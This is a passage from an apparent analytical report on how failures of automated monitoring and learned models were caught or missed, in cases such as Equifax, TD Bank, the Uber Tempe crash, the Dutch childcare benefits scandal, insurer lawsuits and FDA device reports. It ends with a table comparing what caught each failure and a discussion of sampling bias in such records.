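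The CFPB's findings on the error do not explain how Equifax noticed it. They date the repair to 8 April, while Equifax's *Credit Scores* page gives 6 April. Lenders, who had been using the scores to set interest rates, learned of the problem weeks later. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers corrected their customers' terms and that Equifax reimbursed them. That number is small compared with the 600,000 people affected, although many of those people may have received the same terms anyway.

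The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, which it says also covers the company's poor handling of customers' disputes. Equifax paid another $725,000 to settle with New York, where the error lowered the scores of more than 76,000 people, according to Newsday. In Pennsylvania, where about 51,000 people may have received lower scores, it paid a $470,000 penalty, according to the Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*.

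### Payments that the monitoring software never saw

TD Bank's American business failed for longer and paid much more. Its software for detecting money laundering used fixed rules rather than a learned model. The Department of Justice found that the software did not examine 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The unexamined transactions included most cheques and nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks.

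Some people at the bank knew about this fault. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how staff proposed a rule for domestic transfers in 2012 and a senior manager rejected it. An internal review in 2017 stated that the bank was not monitoring these transfers. Later reviews wrongly reported that it was, because the software covered the small share that went abroad. Nobody had checked which types of transaction reached the software.

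The bank was also short of analysts. In 2018, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review. The following year, the head of the anti-money-laundering programme responded to a senior executive's concern partly by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. Managers then judged proposed rules by how much work they would create. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts. Analysts could remove countries from the list but not add them. Adding every high-risk country to the rules for cash machine withdrawals would have raised the number of alerts by more than 250%.

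TD Bank's early rules for monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, did little because they were designed for large wire transfers. One raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five working days, but a Zelle customer could send no more than $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules, yet cited them to at least one regulator as evidence that it was monitoring Zelle. It introduced a rule designed for Zelle in 2023, about six years after it began offering the service.

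Human reviewers caught some of what the software missed. In 2021, a bank employee reported unusual activity in accounts that no automatic alert had flagged, and an analyst linked it to possible human trafficking. In other cases, reviewers reached the right conclusion but the bank was slow to act. In October 2018, investigators asked to close the accounts of a brokerage firm that had moved more than $200 million in suspicious funds, but the bank left the accounts open until July 2019. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion.

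In a 2023 test, replacement software covered more than twice the value of transactions each month than the old system did. Executives saw at least four presentations about this gap, but FinCEN found that the bank began to limit the risk only after a regulator became aware of it. Closing the gap would have meant nearly tripling the anti-money-laundering staff.

TD Bank agreed to pay four authorities a total of $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024). The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also forbids the bank to grow beyond its September 2024 size until it has complied. FinCEN found that the bank wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. That is a tiny fraction of the $18.3 trillion, but it covers only the transactions investigators identified, and nobody can reconstruct every alert that a working system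 would have raised.

In October 2024, the FCA fined Starling Bank about £29 million. Since 2017, its software had compared customers with only part of the official sanctions list, and the bank did not discover this until 2023. Analysts could not have found the problem by reading their alerts more carefully. In April 2025, New York's financial regulator fined Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, $40 million. Its backlog of alerts had grown from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020, and Block needed people to read them.

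### People who supervised learned models

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car used learned models to recognise objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

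A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. She received an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg. The alert came late partly because Uber's software waited one second before acting on an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

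The driver was watching a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for not addressing drivers' tendency to relax when automation works well. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage.

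Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" partly fits this case, since the driver took the legal blame for a system that warned her too late. But she had a duty to watch the road whether or not an alert sounded, and she was watching a video instead.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learned model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores one at a time. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why the model had chosen a file. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official who doesn't know why the model chose an application can check its documents, but cannot tell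 that the model treats foreigners as riskier. The official might also search harder for mistakes because the model selected the file.

For years the authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a missing form or payment, so small mistakes could ruin families. The model was only part of the problem, since some of the best-documented cases began with investigations of childcare agencies in which officials treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, but it is unknown how many did because of the model.

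No alert or reviewer within the authority ended the practice. An internal legal adviser objected in 2017, but managers did not act on her advice. Parents and their lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch privacy regulator found that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the authority €2.75 million. Compensation has cost billions of euros.

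### Lawsuits over insurance claims and student loans

Courts have not yet established the facts in the best-known disputes about American health insurers. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients' families allege that the insurer relied on a model called nH Predict to end payments for nursing care against doctors' advice. The model estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families also allege that managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the model's estimate. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and of good faith to proceed and dismissed the others.

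The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would show that many of the appealed denials were wrong, but not how many of the other 99,800 were, because patients with strong cases or relatives who can handle the paperwork are probably more likely to appeal.

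A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, concerns software that compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. The software is not a learned model. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this description and says that the software speeds up payment of routine claims. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. If the reported times are accurate, a doctor approved each denial but could not have read the patient's file.

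In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million, denying wrongdoing. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had used a learned model that put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and had not tested it for such effects. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which can differ by race because of who attends each college. An analyst could have looked for this pattern before any loan matured by comparing approval rates in the company's records.

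### Incident reports about AI medical devices

American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors may report voluntarily. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's public database for reports about 823 devices that use AI. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, more than 98% of them about fewer than five devices. The other 800 or so devices had fewer than 20 reports between them in those 14 years.

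It is much more likely that most problems with these devices go unreported than that the devices are extraordinarily safe. In 1986, auditors working for Congress estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. That estimate predates the law that made hospitals report, so today's share is probably higher. With AI, it is also unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a malfunction. If a manufacturer promises that a device detects 90% of tumours, the device misses one in ten even when it works as promised. A radiologist who relies on it and overlooks a tumour may not learn of the mistake for a year, and may then have no reason to connect it with the software.

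The reports that do exist often contain too little detail to show whether AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 and could not tell in 148. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues studied 266 reports and traced 82% to the data the device received, such as poor images. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. The pattern in finance is similar, since faulty inputs are easier to record there than a reviewer's misplaced trust.

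Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received fewer than ten reports of problems with a sinus surgery navigation system before its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. The company that now owns the system says there is no credible evidence that AI caused any injury. It is not possible to tell from the reports alone whether AI was responsible, because they do not include the number of operations performed with each version, and surgeons may report problems more readily when a device is new.

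### What caught each failure

The table leaves out the insurance cases, because no court has ruled on the facts.

| Case | Learned model? | Kind of failure | What caught it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | No | Isolated error: a typing mistake | The trader, on a separate risk screen | $48m loss, £61.6m in fines |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Software fault | Staff who saw the positions after trading opened | Over $460m loss, $12m penalty |
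| Equifax, 2022 | Yes, but the fault was in its inputs | Broken input | Equifax, by means it has not explained publicly | $15m penalty, partly for other failings; state settlements |
| TD Bank, 2024 | No | Activity the monitor never saw | Regulators and criminal investigators | $3.1bn |
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Isolated error | Nobody in time | One death |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2013–2019 | Yes | Systematic error against a group | Parents, their lawyer, journalists and politicians | Billions of euros in compensation |
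| Earnest, 2025 (alleged) | Yes | Systematic error against a group | A state attorney general | $2.5m |

Nobody in these cases stopped the failure in time by responding to an alert designed for that purpose. But the cases are almost no evidence of how often alerts work, because a failure that somebody stops in time rarely leads to an enforcement order or an accident report. Suppose one bank's limits stop 999 of 1,000 mistaken orders, and another bank's limits stop one of two. Each bank then has one failure for a regulator to investigate, and the two reports could be identical.

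The cases are also a biased sample of the failures that got through. Input drift and concept drift do not appear in the table, although every lender faces them. They usually build up gradually and break no rule, so a bank absorbs the losses and retrains its model. The nearest public example is Zillow, an American property company that bought houses at prices based partly on its own forecasts. In 2021 it closed that business after writing down its houses by $304 million in one quarter, and its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. Investors learned about this from the company's accounts, and no regulator published an investigation of its monitors.

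Failures that harm people without their knowledge are probably the most under-represented in these records. The Dutch parents knew that the authority was demanding money from them, but a self-employed loan applicant refused by a faulty model sees only the refusal and may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

Hindsight also affects the reports, because investigators know which message mattered and can describe it without the thousands that did not. Citigroup's 284 alerts seem more obvious in a regulator's notice than they would have to the covering desk, which was answering clients' questions about a falling market at the time. To judge how good an alert is, one would need to know how often it had appeared on days when nothing was wrong.

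Firms have some of the missing numbers. Citigroup's New York desk had used its limit on baskets for nine years by the time of the London incident. A log of the orders that the limit cancelled would show how often traders make such mistakes and how many the limit stopped, but firms seldom publish such logs.
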